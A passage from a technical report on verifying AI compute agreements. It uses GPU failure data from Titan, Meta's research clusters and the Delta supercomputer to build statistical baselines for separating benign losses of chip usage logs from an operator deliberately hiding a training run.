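An alternative is to use the chip maker's records. A maker normally wants its products to look reliable, so its incentive is the opposite of the operator's. The trade publication Warranty Week (2026) uses makers' financial accounts to calculate warranty claims as a share of product sales. According to TweakTown's report of the findings, NVIDIA's rate rose from 0.17% in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90% in the fourth, and its annual claims rose from $81 million in 2024 to $894 million in 2025. Warranty Week puts the rate for AMD, a rival maker, at 0.43% in 2024 and 0.69% in 2025.

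These percentages can't replace a baseline, because they measure money rather than chips and NVIDIA's accounts do not separate data center products from gaming cards. The claims also concern products sold earlier, so the ratio changes with current sales as well as with reliability. Still, a fivefold rise within a year suggests that an inspector should update the baseline over time. NVIDIA's unpublished return records would be much more useful, because the inspector could check by serial number whether each chip that an operator reported as dead had been returned.

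A company that advertises its hardware as durable would find it awkward to tell an inspector that it loses a tenth of its chips every year, which may somewhat discourage operators from overstating failures. The blogger Sean Goedecke reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 never to have retired a server with A100 chips, which NVIDIA made from 2020 to 2024. That claim concerns whole servers and does not rule out replacing GPUs inside them, and Goedecke notes that hard data on the lifespan of AI chips is scarce.

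Pooling data from many operators makes it harder for any one of them to control the baseline. But operators still have an incentive to overstate their failures, because they all benefit from a more generous limit, and they have little reason to object when others do the same. The inspector could guard against this by giving more weight to fleets it monitors itself, and by agreeing on the definition of a failure and the method of calculating the alarm level before seeing any counts. The inspector should also leave the site under inspection out of the pool, because concealed losses there would raise the failure rate used to judge it.

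An agreement could also discourage operators from declaring high failure rates by requiring them to surrender every chip they report as dead. An operator that declared a 2% rate and used the full allowance would give up twice as many chips as it would at 1%. To hide 50 logs by claiming chip failures, it would have to hand over 50 chips, and the inspector could test whether they had really failed. This would not work for logs lost from chips that still run. The inspector would need a separate baseline for those losses, which chip failure data cannot provide.

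## The Titan supercomputer: age, burn-in and defective batches

Meta's Llama 3 run was too short to show how failure rates change as chips age. Titan, the Oak Ridge supercomputer, has a much longer record. It was deployed in late 2012 and retired in August 2019, according to *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* by Wang, Oral and colleagues.

*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzes more than 100,000 years of combined operation from Titan's 18,688 GPUs. The catalog entry for the paper's published data gives this total in hours, which must be a mistake, because 18,688 GPUs running for six years accumulate about 112,000 GPU-years.

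### Two kinds of failure and three repairs

Titan's records distinguish two main kinds of GPU failure. In a double-bit error, two bits in the same piece of memory flip. The GPU's error-correcting code can repair one flipped bit but can only detect two, so a double-bit error stops the program. In an off-the-bus failure, the host loses contact with the GPU.

Oak Ridge had to rework the GPUs three times, twice because of their mechanical assembly and once because of their circuit boards. Tiwari and colleagues report that off-the-bus errors, an early mechanical problem, were common until December 2013, when staff traced them to the way the cards had been integrated into the machine and fixed them by soldering. Double-bit errors occurred about once every 160 hours across the whole machine at this stage, less often than the vendor's datasheet had implied.

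The circuit-board defect appeared later. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's web summary, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, GPUs began failing in 2016 because silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on the board. *GPU age-aware scheduling to improve the reliability of leadership jobs on Titan* dates the rise in failed jobs to 2015. Oak Ridge replaced about half the GPUs, but the largest jobs kept failing because they still ran on a mix of old and new GPUs. From July 2017, the scheduler steered these jobs toward the more reliable GPUs.

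*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives counts for the old batch, the GPUs first installed before January 2016. Both kinds of failure turned out to be signs of a failing resistor and often led to replacement.

| Outcome for old-batch GPUs | GPUs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Double-bit error | 3,093 | 16.0% |
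| Off the bus | 1,127 | 5.8% |
| No recorded failure of either kind | 15,099 | 78.2% |
| Total | 19,319 | 100% |

Only a few GPUs in the new batch failed. Min and colleagues left that batch out because its failures had different causes from those in the old batch, and pooling the two would have been misleading.

The failure rate calculated from these records depends heavily on what an operator counts. One double-bit error every 160 hours is about 0.3% per chip-year. Dividing the 4,220 old-batch failures by the whole machine's 112,000 chip-years gives about 4%. Titan used more than 30,000 GPUs in its 18,688 slots, so at least 11,300 must have been removed before the end, or about 10% per chip-year. *GATE* bases a depreciation rate of 0.3 a year on Titan, which is three times the removal rate and about eight times the 4% failure rate.

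### Hazard and the bathtub curve

An average over seven years hides the effect of age. Hazard is the rate at which chips fail at a given age, among those still working. Engineers often describe it with a bathtub curve, which starts high because some new parts have manufacturing faults, stays low and flat once those parts have failed, and rises again as the remaining parts wear out.

Burn-in testing means running new chips hard before they enter service, so that the weak ones fail during the test. The operator's later records therefore omit many of the early failures. An inspector needs to know whether each chip was registered before or after burn-in. If chips were registered before, the registry will include those that failed during the test, some of which may never have produced a log.

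The Weibull model is a common way to describe a changing hazard:

h(t) = (k / b) × (t / b)^(k − 1)

Here *t* is the chip's age, *b* is the age by which 63% of chips have failed, and *k* sets the shape of the curve. The hazard falls with age if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The probability that a chip is still working at age *t* is

S(t) = e^(−(t / b)^k)

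A single Weibull curve cannot produce the whole bathtub, but a mixture of two or more can come close.

For Titan's old batch, Min and colleagues' fit implies a *k* of 5 for off-the-bus failures, so doubling a GPU's age would multiply its hazard by 16. Fitting the double-bit errors required a mixture of two curves. The main curve has about 60% of the weight and a *k* of about 7, so doubling the age multiplies its hazard by around 70. The other describes GPUs that would almost never have failed within Titan's lifetime. Off-the-bus failures were most common at an age of about three and a half years, which is also when double-bit errors first peaked.

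The low rate of double-bit errors on Titan between June 2013 and February 2015 resembles the flat middle of the bathtub curve. Titan's data also clearly show the rise in failures at the end of the curve, but a defective component caused it, so the data don't show when a K20X without the defect would have worn out.

Titan shows little sign of early failures. Tiwari and colleagues partly credit stress tests that removed bad GPUs before the machine entered service. The off-the-bus errors of 2013 came early in Titan's life, but soldering ended them, whereas failures from weak chips would have tapered off gradually. The second curve for double-bit errors could represent early failures, since its best estimate for *k* is 0.6, which is below 1. However, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.2, so the hazard for this group could have been falling, constant or slightly rising.

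### Chips that leave before they fail

Most of the old-batch GPUs did not fail during the observation period. Some were still running when Titan closed, and Oak Ridge had removed others in the mass replacement. Statisticians call such observations censored, meaning that each GPU lasted at least until a known age, but the age at which it would have failed is unknown.

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates survival by counting each chip only while it is under observation. Suppose an operator installs 100 chips. In the first year 10 fail, and the operator then removes 40 that still work. In the second year 10 of the remaining 50 fail. Since 90% of the chips survive the first year and 80% of the remaining 50 survive the second, the estimated two-year survival rate is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Counting the 40 removed chips as survivors would give 80%, and counting them as failures would give 40%.

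The method assumes that a chip's removal is unrelated to how close it was to failing. If an operator removes chips that show signs of failing, the method will overestimate survival, and a baseline built on that estimate will be too strict for operators who leave such chips running.

An inspector should count a removed chip as censored only if the operator has handed over its usage logs up to the day of removal. Otherwise, the operator could retire a chip that had done forbidden work, and its logs would not be counted as missing.

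The same idea allows fair comparisons between batches, which have to be made at the same ages. Few of Titan's newer GPUs failed, but none ran for more than about three years and seven months, and old-batch GPUs also rarely failed in their first two years.

### Comparing two fleets age by age

The log-rank test makes this comparison. Each time a failure occurs, it takes all the chips observed at that age and works out how many failures each group should have had if the groups shared one hazard. If *d* chips fail at some age, when *n_A* of the *n* chips under observation belong to group A, the expected number in that group is

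E = d × n_A / n

The test adds up these expected numbers over all ages and compares the total with the failures that group A actually had. For two groups, the variance of the difference is the sum, over all ages, of

V = d × (n_A / n) × (1 − n_A / n) × (n − d) / (n − 1)

For simplicity, this illustration groups missing logs by the chips' age in years. The inspected site has mostly young chips, and the reference fleet has mostly older ones.

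| Age of chips | Site chips | Reference chips | Missing logs in both | Expected at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 9,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 27 |
| Second year | 1,000 | 9,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 230 | 47 |

Suppose that 80 of the 230 missing logs are at the site. A site with so many young chips should have had about 47, and 80 is more than seven standard deviations above that. A comparison that ignores age hides this excess and makes the site look better than the reference fleet, because the site has half the chips but only 35% of the missing logs.

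*Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) applied the log-rank test to Titan's off-the-bus failures. It treated a GPU as censored once it had a double-bit error, because a later off-the-bus failure could no longer be observed, and so 94% of the observations were censored. Failure times still differed between vertical levels of a cabinet and between positions on a circuit board (p < 0.01 for each), but not clearly between slots at the same level (p ≈ 0.08).

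A log-rank test can miss a real difference if one group loses more logs early and the other loses more later, because the excesses cancel. An inspector should therefore also look at the survival curves.

### Heat and position

Titan's GPUs were in 200 cabinets, each with three stacked cages. Tiwari and colleagues found that GPUs in the top cage were on average more than 10°F hotter than those in the bottom cage. In Clark and colleagues' model, GPUs in the bottom cage typically lasted about 1.9 times as long before falling off the bus as those in the top cage, and GPUs in the middle cage lasted about 1.3 times as long as those in the top.

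Because the hazard rose so steeply with age, these differences had a large effect on failure rates. The next table uses the fitted values published by Min and colleagues to compare two GPUs in the same slot and node position of an average cabinet. For each year of age, it gives the chance that a GPU still working at the start of the year has either kind of failure during it.

| Year of age | Top cage | Bottom cage |
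|---|---|---|
| First | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Second | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| Third | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Fourth | 23% | 0.6% |
| Fifth | 48% | 2.3% |

These figures come from a model of one defective batch, so they aren't a suitable baseline elsewhere. But they show that a single failure rate for all of Titan's GPUs would have been badly wrong for most of them.

A GPU's lifetime also depended on its cabinet. In Min and colleagues' model, a GPU in a cabinet one standard deviation worse than average had a typical life about 10–12% shorter and roughly twice the hazard at any given age. Cabinets that were bad for one kind of failure were nearly always bad for the other. GPUs tended to fail sooner in rows near a wall, where Min and colleagues suspect heat escaped less easily. The model's predictions improved greatly when it allowed for differences between cabinets, and much less when it also allowed for similarities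 between neighboring ones.

Heat explains the differences between nodes on the same circuit board less clearly. Both papers found that the same two of the four nodes on each board failed sooner, and Min and colleagues attribute this to temperature. But they place those two nodes below the others, while Clark and colleagues place them above. The air was warmer higher up, so temperature fits the earlier failures only if Clark and colleagues' placement is correct.

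Position also affected how hard the GPUs worked. Titan's scheduler tended to give a job to cabinets that were close together in the machine's cable network but not always next to each other on the floor. Clark and colleagues therefore modeled both kinds of distance, which fitted the data far better than physical distance alone. Physical location probably accounted for more of the variation than network location, but the estimated probability of that is only 73%. Oak Ridge National Laboratory also reports that the hazard depended on job scheduling as well as distance from cool air.

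An inspector could use these patterns to check an operator's claim that logs are missing because chips failed. If chips in a data center normally fail in the hottest racks, but the missing logs come equally from hot and cool ones, failure is a poor explanation for at least some of them. However, an operator who knows the pattern could evade this check by running the forbidden job on chips in hot racks.

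### Building an age-adjusted baseline

To allow for age, batch and location, the inspector gives each chip its own probability of a benign loss and adds these up. If a chip has age *a* at the start of a monitoring period of length *d*, and *S* is the survival curve for its batch and location, the probability that it fails during the period is

q = 1 − S(a + d) / S(a)

In the fitted model, a one-year-old GPU in Titan's top cage had about a 0.03% chance of failing in the next 90 days, and a three-year-old one had about a 3.3% chance. To predict the number of missing logs from these rates, the inspector also has to assume what share of failures destroy a log and allow for logs lost by working chips.

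The baseline is the sum over all *n* chips:

λ = q_1 + q_2 + … + q_n

Suppose a site has 16,000 chips and must provide one log for each, all covering the same 90 days. Half the chips are new, with an assumed loss rate of 3% per chip-year, and half are older, with an assumed rate of 1%.

| Group | Chips | Assumed rate per chip-year | Loss probability in 90 days | Expected missing logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
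| New | 8,000 | 3% | 0.74% | 59.2 |
| Older | 8,000 | 1% | 0.25% | 19.7 |
| Both | 16,000 | – | – | 78.9 |

If the inspector assumed 1% for every chip, the baseline would be only 39.5 missing logs. The plain Poisson test still works when the probabilities differ between chips, as long as losses are independent. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 0.1%, the inspector should set the alarm at 109 missing logs with the age-adjusted baseline and at 61 with the flat one. An honest operator with this mixture of chips would trigger the 61-log alarm about 98% of the time.

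The opposite mistake helps a dishonest operator. If all 16,000 chips were older but the inspector accepted that half were new, the operator could hide 48 logs with less than a 0.1% chance of an alarm. The inspector should get installation dates and batch numbers from the chip maker or the registry instead of relying on the operator.

Separate baselines for each group also make the test more sensitive. Suppose 79 logs are missing, the expected number, but 39 of them belong to older chips. An honest operator would lose that many from the older group in only about one in 12,000 quarters. The total looks normal because the new chips lost fewer logs than expected.

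The example assumes that new chips fail more often, as in the early part of a bathtub curve, but on Titan the old GPUs were less reliable. If the two groups are the same size, the expected number of missing logs is the same whichever group has the higher failure rate. At a site with 12,000 new chips and 4,000 older ones, the baseline is about 99 missing logs if the new chips have the 3% rate and about 59 if the older ones do.

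### Titan as a guide to current chips

Titan's K20X GPUs had 6 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory, not the high-bandwidth memory that current AI chips use and that caused 72 of the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run. Titan was also air-cooled, so a liquid-cooled cluster may not have the same difference between upper and lower positions. The corroding resistor was a fault of particular boards.

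Newer NVIDIA chips still fail in some of the same ways as Titan's. *Story of Two GPUs* counts newer chips as failed when they fall off the bus, and Cui (2025) reproduces records of a double-bit error that ended a job on an H100 in November 2024, nearly 23 hours after the job started. This single case confirms that double-bit errors still occur, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

There is much less evidence on how hazard changes with age in newer chips. The Llama 3 run and Lablup's record of its B200 cluster each cover less than two months, which is too short to distinguish early failures from a steady rate. Goedecke notes that modern AI data centers have existed for only a few years. He found no evidence that Summit, Titan's successor, needed to have its roughly 27,000 GPUs replaced wholesale between 2018 and 2024. He also repeats an anonymous commenter's claim that an academic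 cluster lost fewer than 20% of its GPUs in six years, which would be less than 4% per chip-year. Both observations are weak evidence, but they suggest that Titan's wave of failures was unusual.

An inspector would gain more from adopting Titan's record-keeping than from reusing its failure rates. The data that Ostrouchov and colleagues released list each GPU's serial number, batch, location, time in service and type of failure. If a chip registry recorded the same details for current chips, and whether each chip's logs survived, an inspector could estimate the hazard directly and update the estimate every quarter.

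### When a whole batch goes bad

A baseline from Titan's early years would have been far too low once the resistors began to corrode. At one double-bit error every 160 hours, an inspector would have expected 13.5 errors in 90 days and set the alarm threshold at 27. The old batch averaged about 115 double-bit failures per quarter over Titan's whole life, so the worst quarters must have had at least that many. If each failure had destroyed a log, an honest laboratory would have triggered the alarm repeatedly.

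Physical evidence could have cleared Titan's operator, because an inspector can see silver sulfide on a resistor and deleting a log doesn't produce it. Suppose an operator blames a defect like this for a surge in missing logs, but half of the supposedly dead boards are sound. If an inspector picked ten of those boards at random, the chance that all ten would show the defect is about one in a thousand. Corrosion alone would not prove that a board had stopped working when the operator claimed, so the inspector would also want power readings or the maker's test results.

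Replacing the chips would be riskier for verification than the failures. Half of Titan's GPUs is about 9,300 chips, more than twice the number needed for the 30-day Chinchilla-280B run in Shavit's example. If those chips kept their logs in their own memory and went back to the maker unread, the inspector could lose the record of a whole training run in a repair that everyone agreed was necessary. The inspector would need to copy the logs before the chips left the building, and to count any uncopied log as missing, even if the chip's board was plainly defective.

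## Meta's research clusters and the Delta supercomputer: failures that come in groups

Corroding resistors made thousands of Titan's GPUs fail over several years. Other shared causes, such as power cuts and bad firmware updates, act much faster. They violate the binomial and Poisson tests' assumption that each log goes missing independently of the others.

Two studies of large GPU systems show how failures come in groups. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) analyzes 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with about 24,000 NVIDIA A100 chips in total. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan et al., 2025) covers Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. Most of the Delta evidence comes from 855 days of errors on its 848 A40 and A100 chips, because its H100s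 were new and little used.

### One machine that fails repeatedly

Meta's engineers called servers "lemon nodes" if they kept causing job failures but routine health checks did not catch them. They found 40 such servers, which made up 1.2% of one cluster and 1.7% of the other. Faulty GPUs were the most common cause, followed by faulty memory modules. Once Meta began to detect and remove these servers, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%.

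In a more extreme case on Delta, four GPUs produced all 38,905 uncontained memory errors, and one of the four produced 99% of them. In this type of error, a chip fails to confine corrupted data to the program that was using it. These errors made up more than 60% of all the errors in the study. One persisted for 17 days in May 2022 because nobody reset the GPU.

These repeated errors matter much less for missing logs, because a chip can lose its log for a given period only once. The 848 GPUs ran for about 1,990 chip-years and had about 20 uncontained memory errors per chip-year, but only four GPUs developed the problem, a rate of 0.2% per chip-year. An inspector who built a baseline from the error count would allow about 10,000 times too many losses. Similarly, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 numerical faults to seven servers, so even if every fault had destroyed a log, no more than seven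 servers' logs would have been missing in any one period.

If losses are independent, a few unreliable machines do not make the total number of missing logs harder to predict. When chip *i* has probability *q_i* of losing its log, the total's variance is the sum of *q_i* × (1 − *q_i*) over all chips. This is never larger than the binomial variance for chips that all have the average probability. Unreliable machines can still mislead an inspector who treats each quarter's losses as separate evidence, because the same server may lose its logs every quarter until someone replaces it.

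### One event that affects many chips

Delta's records also show single faults that spread from chip to chip. NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same server, had 2,987 errors. About 84% of these affected one GPU, but 5% affected four or more, and 35 errors affected all eight GPUs in a server. Delta had only six servers with eight A100s, so those 35 errors also recurred on the same few machines.

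Most of the other chains of errors that Cui and colleagues describe stayed inside one GPU. For example, a failure to communicate with the GPU's power-management unit led to a memory-management error 82% of the time, and 97% of the jobs that encountered such a failure crashed. A chain like this leaves several entries in the error records but can cause the loss of at most one GPU's log.

The repair can affect more chips than the fault did. Delta's staff restart the whole server instead of resetting one GPU, to keep the server's software consistent. In one case, a fault in a single GPU's system processor put the server out of service for 23 hours. A restart could destroy unsaved usage log entries from the server's other chips.

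System-wide outages were rarer, with eight on Delta in the 855 days. The network caused three, the file system two and maintenance two, and the other happened after a tornado made the power supply fluctuate. None came from a GPU failure, so a study that counted only GPU failures would have missed all eight. Cui and colleagues do not report how many chips each outage stopped or whether any were permanently damaged.

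The layout of the hardware gives some idea of how many chips a shared fault could reach.

| Shared equipment or fault | Chips that could be affected together |
|---|---|
| NVLink fault on Delta | Usually 1, sometimes 2 to 8 |
| Restart of one Delta A40 or A100 server | 4 or 8 |
| One rack in Meta's research clusters | 16 |
| Ten racks that share part of Meta's network | 160 |
| One NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 |
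| System-wide outage on Delta | Up to the whole machine |

Kokolis and colleagues expect systems such as NVIDIA's GB200 to make the rack, instead of the server, the unit of repair. One repair could then take 72 chips out of service, even if only one had failed.

Software bugs can affect machines that share no equipment. A driver bug was the main cause of job failures in one of Meta's research clusters in late 2023, and a code regression caused the GPUs' system processors to time out until Meta applied a patch. The firmware bug that made drives read-only in Meta's later training job is closer to log loss, because those drives could not have stored new logs. They would still have held older logs, so an operator could not blame this bug for losing those. Salpekar and colleagues do not say how many drives were affected.

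A network fault could stop logs from reaching the inspector's server. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.051% of the switches that connect a rack to the network had a critical error or crashed each month. At that rate, a site with 16,384 chips, 16 chips per rack and one switch per rack would have about 1.5 switch failures in 90 days, which would cut off about 25 chips. The logs would survive if the chips could store them until the connection returned, or if each server were connected to a second switch, as at Alibaba.

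The overall failure rate also changes over time. In the larger of Meta's two clusters, it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, averaged over 30 days. At the cluster's typical rate of 6.5, 2,000 servers in constant use would have about 390 failures in 30 days, and chance alone would usually change that by about 20. At the lowest and highest observed rates, they would have about 150 and 1,050 failures. Some of the variation came from new health checks, which revealed faults that had probably existed before. The smaller cluster had the same design but a rate of only 2.3, possibly because its workloads strained the GPUs less.

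### How grouping changes the test

Overdispersion means that counts vary more than the binomial or Poisson model allows. To measure it, suppose chips come in groups of *m*, such as servers, and each chip has probability *q* of losing its log. Let *r* be the correlation between losses on two chips in the same group. If *r* is 0, the two losses are independent, and if *r* is 1, the chips lose both logs or neither.

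Each chip contributes *q*(1 − *q*) to the variance. Each chip also has *m* − 1 neighbors, and each of those adds *r* × *q*(1 − *q*). For *n* chips in independent groups, the variance of the total is therefore

Variance = n × q × (1 − q) × [1 + (m − 1) × r]

The part in square brackets is the variance factor, which is the variance divided by the binomial model's variance. The next table applies it to the earlier example of 16,384 chips over 90 days, where an assumed loss rate of 1% per chip-year gives 40.4 expected missing logs.

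| Chips per group (m) | Correlation (r) | Variance factor | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| 72 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 18 |
| 72 | 1 | 72 | 54 |

A weak correlation in a large group can increase the variance as much as a perfect correlation in a small one. When *r* is 0.1, a chip whose neighbor has lost its log has only about a 10% chance of losing its own. In a 72-chip rack, this correlation multiplies the variance by about eight.

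Suppose that logs disappear only for whole servers, each with eight chips. The site has 2,048 servers, and the expected loss is 40.4 / 8, or 5.05 servers. Under the Poisson formula, the chance of losing 13 or more servers is 0.22%, and the chance of losing 14 or more is 0.08%. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 0.1%, the inspector must set the alarm at 14 servers, or 112 chips. The earlier alarm of 62 chips would go off whenever eight or more servers lost their logs, which would happen to an honest operator in about 14% of quarters.

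The higher alarm level also gives a dishonest operator more room to hide whole servers among the real failures.

| Servers hidden | Chips hidden | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 3% |
| 6 | 48 | 14% |
| 9 | 72 | 57% |
| 12 | 96 | 96% |

When losses were independent, hiding only 30 logs set off the alarm 92% of the time. Six servers running for 90 days provide 4,320 chip-days, and a GPT-3-sized run needs about 3,600 by Shavit's figures. An operator could therefore hide such a run by claiming that six servers had failed, and would have an 86% chance of passing.

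With racks of 72 chips, losing one rack alone is enough to trigger the 62-chip alarm. If the usual 40 chips were also missing logs across the rest of the site, the total would be 112. That is almost impossible if chips fail independently, but a single tripped circuit breaker could have caused the excess.

But raising the alarm threshold to allow for rack failures would make the test nearly useless. If all losses came in whole racks, the site would lose an average of 0.56 racks per quarter, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would require a threshold of five racks, or 360 chips.

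### Fitting a model to past losses

Statisticians commonly use two models for counts that vary too much. The beta-binomial model is suited to groups of known size. It assumes that each group has its own loss probability, drawn at random from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Given that probability, the chips in the group lose their logs independently. Different groups do not affect each other. The probability that a group of *m* chips has *k* missing logs is

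P(k) = [m! / (k! (m − k)!)] × B(k + α, m − k + β) / B(α, β)

Here B is the beta function, and α and β set the shape of the distribution. The average loss probability is *q* = α / (α + β), and the correlation within a group is *r* = 1 / (α + β + 1).

To estimate *r*, the inspector calculates the average loss probability from past data and the variance *v* of the number of missing logs per group:

r = (v / [m × q × (1 − q)] − 1) / (m − 1)

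Suppose the inspector has ten quarters of records from the 16,384-chip site and is satisfied that all the losses were benign. Each rack has nine servers with eight chips each.

| Event | Number in ten quarters | Missing logs |
|---|---|---|
| One chip loses its log | 250 | 250 |
| A whole server loses its logs | 10 | 80 |
| A whole rack loses its logs | 1 | 72 |
| Total | 261 | 402 |

The average is 40.2 missing logs per quarter, nearly the same as before. The loss probability *q* is 0.245% per chip per quarter. The number of missing logs per server has a variance of 0.0712, compared with 0.0196 under the binomial model, so the variance factor is 3.6 and *r* is 0.38.

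The fitted model matches the variance of the missing logs but not their pattern. Over the ten quarters, it predicts about 91 cases in which a server is missing two to seven logs, but the records contain none. It predicts only about two cases in which a server is missing all eight, but there were 19, including the nine in the failed rack. It also treats servers as independent, so it cannot represent nine of them failing together.

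The negative binomial model works with the site's total instead of with groups. It assumes that the loss rate for the whole site varies randomly from one quarter to the next, following a gamma distribution, and that losses are independent once the rate is fixed. This is a better description of Meta's changing failure rate than of a sudden rack failure. The probability of *k* missing logs in a quarter is

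P(k) = [Γ(k + θ) / (k! Γ(θ))] × [θ / (θ + λ)]^θ × [λ / (θ + λ)]^k

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole, and λ is the average number of losses. The extra parameter, θ, controls how much the rate varies. The variance is λ + λ²/θ, so a small θ means a lot of variation, and a very large θ brings the model back to the Poisson. An estimate of θ comes from the variance *v* of past quarterly totals:

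θ = λ² / (v − λ)

If *v* is no larger than λ, the data show no overdispersion and the Poisson model will do.

Suppose that past totals averaged 40.4 with a standard deviation of 12, about twice what the Poisson model predicts. Then *v* is 144 and θ is about 15.8. The alarm threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate rises from 62 to 87 missing logs. An inspector who kept the threshold at 62 would accuse an honest operator in about 5% of quarters. But with a threshold of 87, the test would detect 30 hidden logs only about 10% of the time.

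Both models depend on having enough past data to include the rare events that matter most. In the ten-quarter example, the quarterly total would typically have a standard deviation of about 9 without rack failures and about 25 with them. If racks fail on average once in ten quarters, there is a 37% chance that a ten-quarter record contains no rack failure. An inspector relying on such a record would set the alarm threshold too low and then treat the first rack failure as evidence of cheating. Data from other sites would help only if those sites have similar racks, power supplies and software.

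### Counting events instead of chips

An inspector can avoid much of this difficulty by counting each shared failure once. The number of independent events should follow the Poisson distribution much more closely than the number of missing logs does. The ten-quarter record contains 261 events, or 26.1 per quarter. At that average, setting the alarm at 44 events in a quarter keeps the false-alarm rate just below 0.1%.

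The inspector, not the operator, should decide in advance what counts as one event, because the operator could merge many losses into one to help it pass. Missing logs might count as one event only if the chips share a server, power circuit or firmware version and the losses began within a stated time of each other. The error records also need sorting, because one fault can produce several entries. In Meta's two research clusters, 43% and 63% of PCIe connection errors came with a separate record that a GPU had fallen off the bus.

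Suppose 126 logs are missing next quarter. The operator attributes 72 to a power failure in one rack and 24 to faults in three whole servers. The other 30 are from chips spread across the site. The inspector finds good evidence for the rack failure and two of the server faults, but none for the third, and so counts the eight chips in that server separately.

| Missing logs | Evidence of a shared cause | Count in the test |
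|---|---|---|
| 72 in one rack | Yes | 1 |
| 16 in two servers | Yes | 2 |
| 8 in one server | No | 8 |
| 30 on scattered chips | None claimed | 30 |
| Total: 126 | – | 41 |

The count is below 44, so it raises no alarm. But testing the 126 missing logs against the usual baseline of about 40 would have led to an accusation. If the operator had produced no evidence of the rack failure, those 72 chips would have counted separately and raised the total to 112.

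Counting events also makes the test much more sensitive than allowing for a larger total. At this site, rack failures cause only 18% of the missing logs but 85% of the variance. An inspector who counted chips and fully allowed for rack and server failures would have to set the alarm at 186 missing logs. An operator who hid 100 logs would then trigger it only about 10% of the time, usually because a real rack failure happened in the same quarter. If the hidden logs looked like separate chip failures, the event test would detect 30 of them more than 99% of the time.

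The event test is much weaker if the operator can pass off the hidden logs as one shared failure. A false claim about one 72-chip rack would add only one event to the count, yet the rack provides 6,480 chip-days in 90 days, nearly enough for two GPT-3-sized runs.

### Evidence for a shared cause

The protection therefore depends on what the inspector accepts as evidence. A power failure should appear in readings from a meter the inspector trusts, and other equipment on the same circuit should have stopped at the same moment. If the operator says a rack lost power but the network switch on the same supply kept running, the missing logs need another explanation. The tornado at Delta would be easy to confirm from weather records and the staff's public status updates about the system's outages.

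The best evidence for a firmware bug is the same fault at other sites running the same version, along with the manufacturer's account of it. Machines at the inspected site running other versions should have kept their logs. A claimed cooling failure should come with temperature alarms and signs that nearby chips slowed down or shut off. Operators should also have to report each failure soon after it happens, so that they cannot wait until the missing logs are counted and then look for a power cut to explain them.

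Proof that an event happened does not prove that it destroyed the logs. Logs in a chip's non-volatile memory should survive a power cut, so an inspector would expect to read most of them once the rack was running again. A power surge might have damaged the chips, but the inspector could then examine them physically. An operator could also cut the power deliberately, and the readings would still be genuine.

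The inspector should therefore test how often confirmed group failures occur, using a separate baseline for each type. If rack failures average 0.1 per quarter, an honest operator would lose two or more racks in the same quarter only about 0.5% of the time. Such a loss would justify a closer look at the racks, but would not by itself be enough for an accusation.

Strict evidence rules burden honest operators, because some real faults are hard to document. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, studied 72,550 repair tickets from an AI computing platform. They found that 49% involved more than one layer of the system, such as hardware and firmware. One of their six fault classes covers failures that produce no observable signal. Tickets that involved all four layers took an average of 36.5 days to resolve,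 compared with 5.5 days for those confined to one. An operator may therefore not know the cause of a recent failure when the inspector arrives.

Kulkarni and colleagues also warn that faults recorded together may be independent failures that happened at the same time. Even an honest operator's repair tickets are therefore weak evidence of a shared cause.

If the inspector refused every claim of a server-wide fault at the example site, the event test's false-alarm rate would rise from 0.1% to about 14%, because each real server failure would count as eight events. Accepting every claim would restore the low rate but let the operator hide whole servers. The inspector could instead treat a plausible but unproven claim as pending, set a deadline for the evidence, and limit how many chips can be pending at once.

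Excusing a group failure from the statistical test should not exempt its chips from physical inspection or compute accounting.

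## Losses concentrated in one period of activity, with a precedent from ship tracking

An operator could hide so few logs that a site's total barely changes, but still be detected if most of them come from chips that worked on the same job. Fisheries researchers face a similar problem when a vessel's tracking signal stops, because bad reception causes many gaps and crews cause others by switching off the transmitter.

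Ships broadcast their positions by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS) to help avoid collisions. According to *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (2023), a moving ship sends its position every 2 to 10 seconds, and a ship at anchor every 3 minutes. Satellites and shore stations collect the messages. In *Detecting suspicious activities at sea*, Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018) attribute gaps in these messages to three causes: too many ships transmitting in one place, poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver, and deliberate disabling.

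### Telling a switched-off transmitter from a lost signal

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, searched 3.7 billion AIS messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019 for deliberate disabling. They began by discarding the gaps that poor reception could easily explain:

- **Gaps within 50 nautical miles of shore.** Signals interfere with each other in crowded coastal waters, and ships can drop out as they pass from shore stations to satellite coverage.
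- **Gaps in areas of poor reception.** They kept only areas where satellites should receive more than ten positions per vessel per day.
- **Gaps shorter than 12 hours.** The number of satellites overhead varies too much over shorter periods.

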